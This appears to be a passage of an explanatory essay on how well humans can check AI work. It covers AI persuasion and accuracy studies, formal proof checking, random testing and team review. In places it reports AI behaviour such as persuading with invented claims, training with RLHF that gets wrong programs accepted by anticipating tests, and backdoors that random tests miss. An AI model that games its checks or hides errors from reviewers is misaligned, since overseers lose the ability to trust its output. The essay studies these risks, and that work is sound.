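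The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. A limit on length might help people who check AI answers, but the AI would still be persuasive, since the coached debaters moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

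Participants were also poor at sensing when claims were false. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

These results do not measure how often people accept wrong answers. Policy opinions have no answer key, nobody asked participants to look for errors, and the AI was instructed to persuade. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This fading does little to protect checkers, because they usually approve an answer soon after reading the argument for it.

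In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined whether making a system more persuasive also makes it less accurate, using conversations with 76,977 people. They used a language model to judge the accuracy of 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. In one condition, a reward model chose from at least 12 candidate replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The table shows how this and other changes affected people's opinions and the share of accurate claims, in percentage points.

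| Change | Persuasive effect | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Replies selected by a reward model, Llama 3.1 models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Version of GPT-4o from March 2025 rather than August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on successful persuasive conversations, Llama 3.1 models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use invented information, largest Llama 3.1 model | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

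The first two changes made the models more persuasive and less accurate. Instructions to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive of eight strategies, but they also made the newer GPT-4o less accurate, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to keep making claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing them, according to AIhub.

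But inaccuracy did not seem to be what persuaded people. Telling a model to invent information led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive, and the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is therefore not inevitable. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

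### Checks that do not rely on an argument

Some checks give the same result however convincing the accompanying text is. Leike describes an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a simple program can check every step. If the program works correctly, it accepts only proofs that follow from the stated axioms. Then f is zero for invalid proofs, and by the formula every accepted proof is valid even if the AI system fails 99% of the time.

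People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a valid proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass verification. Checking the statement is usually a much smaller task than reading the whole proof, but it brings back some of the risk of misreading.

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language of this kind. In 2024 it solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. Lean could check every step of the proofs, but people had to judge whether the translations matched the original problems. When a system writes its proof in ordinary prose, mathematicians have to check the argument by reading it, and it may look just as polished when it is wrong.

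Formal checking is harder to apply outside mathematics. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argues that describing exactly what a program should do, in the form a formal checker needs, can take as much work as writing the program. For many decisions, such as which refrigerator would suit someone best, nobody knows how to write such a description.

Tests of a program are easier to write, and explanations do not affect their results. Their weakness is that they cover only some inputs. If a faulty program fails on a share q of inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is

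chance of passing = (1 − q)^n

A program that fails on 10% of inputs passes three random tests 73% of the time, but passes 34 only about 3% of the time. One that fails on 1% of inputs still passes 34 tests 71% of the time. Random tests would almost never reveal a backdoor that responds only to one secret password. They are therefore good at catching ordinary mistakes but bad at catching errors that someone has hidden. If the system can anticipate the tests, even common failures may get through, as happened with the two-test reward in the RLHF experiment.

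Running a program can also be dangerous if it might contain malicious code. People then have to read the code before running it, and Leike says that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In that case, checking the program would no longer be easier than writing it.

### Would trained teams with tools do better?

Most participants in the experiments on explanations were crowdworkers who had a few minutes per question and no tools. A company deciding whether to trust a powerful AI system could give a team of specialists weeks to check it, with help from software and other AI systems. The results may therefore understate how well careful checking works.

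The RLHF experiment itself provides one reason to think so. According to Wen and colleagues, the answer key for its reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Human readers could evidently find the right answers, but people given three minutes accepted up to 70% of the wrong ones. Much of that failure may be due to the time limit rather than a lasting inability to judge such answers.

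Several checkers can also catch more wrong answers than one checker can. Suppose three people each accept 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the team accepts an answer only if all three do. If their judgments are independent, the team accepts 61% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 89% with one checker to 97% with three. The team could then recheck the answers it rejected.

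Tools could help a team find errors that its members would miss. Leike reports that people found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model supplied criticisms, even though the model was no better than people at the task. Confirming a specific criticism is often easier than finding the flaw unaided. The team could also reject anything that the system cannot support with evidence. Leike accepts that this would mean discarding some correct work, but he thinks that even discarding a lot of it might be tolerable for safety research.

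There are also good reasons to doubt that a team would do much better. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, students who could write and run tests still accepted far more wrong programs after the model was trained with RLHF than before. Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI were less accurate when some of its advice was wrong. Expertise and tools do not protect people from errors that both miss, and training a model on a team's approval would favour those errors.

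Team members may also make the same mistakes. If the same misleading passage convinces all three, the team accepts 40% of wrong answers, the same as one person would. An AI critic may have the same blind spots as the system it criticises, especially if developers trained both in similar ways. The people who wrote the answer key for the reading task had to understand a story written for human readers, but a more capable system might produce work that specialists cannot follow even after several weeks.

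The hardest case is an answer the system cannot explain at all. Leike discusses a hypothetical AI that predicts biological processes very well and uses this ability to design a drug, but cannot explain why the drug should work. Specialists with an equally capable assistant could not tell from the design whether the drug was safe. They would have to test it on people, and even a clinical trial could miss side effects that take many years to appear.
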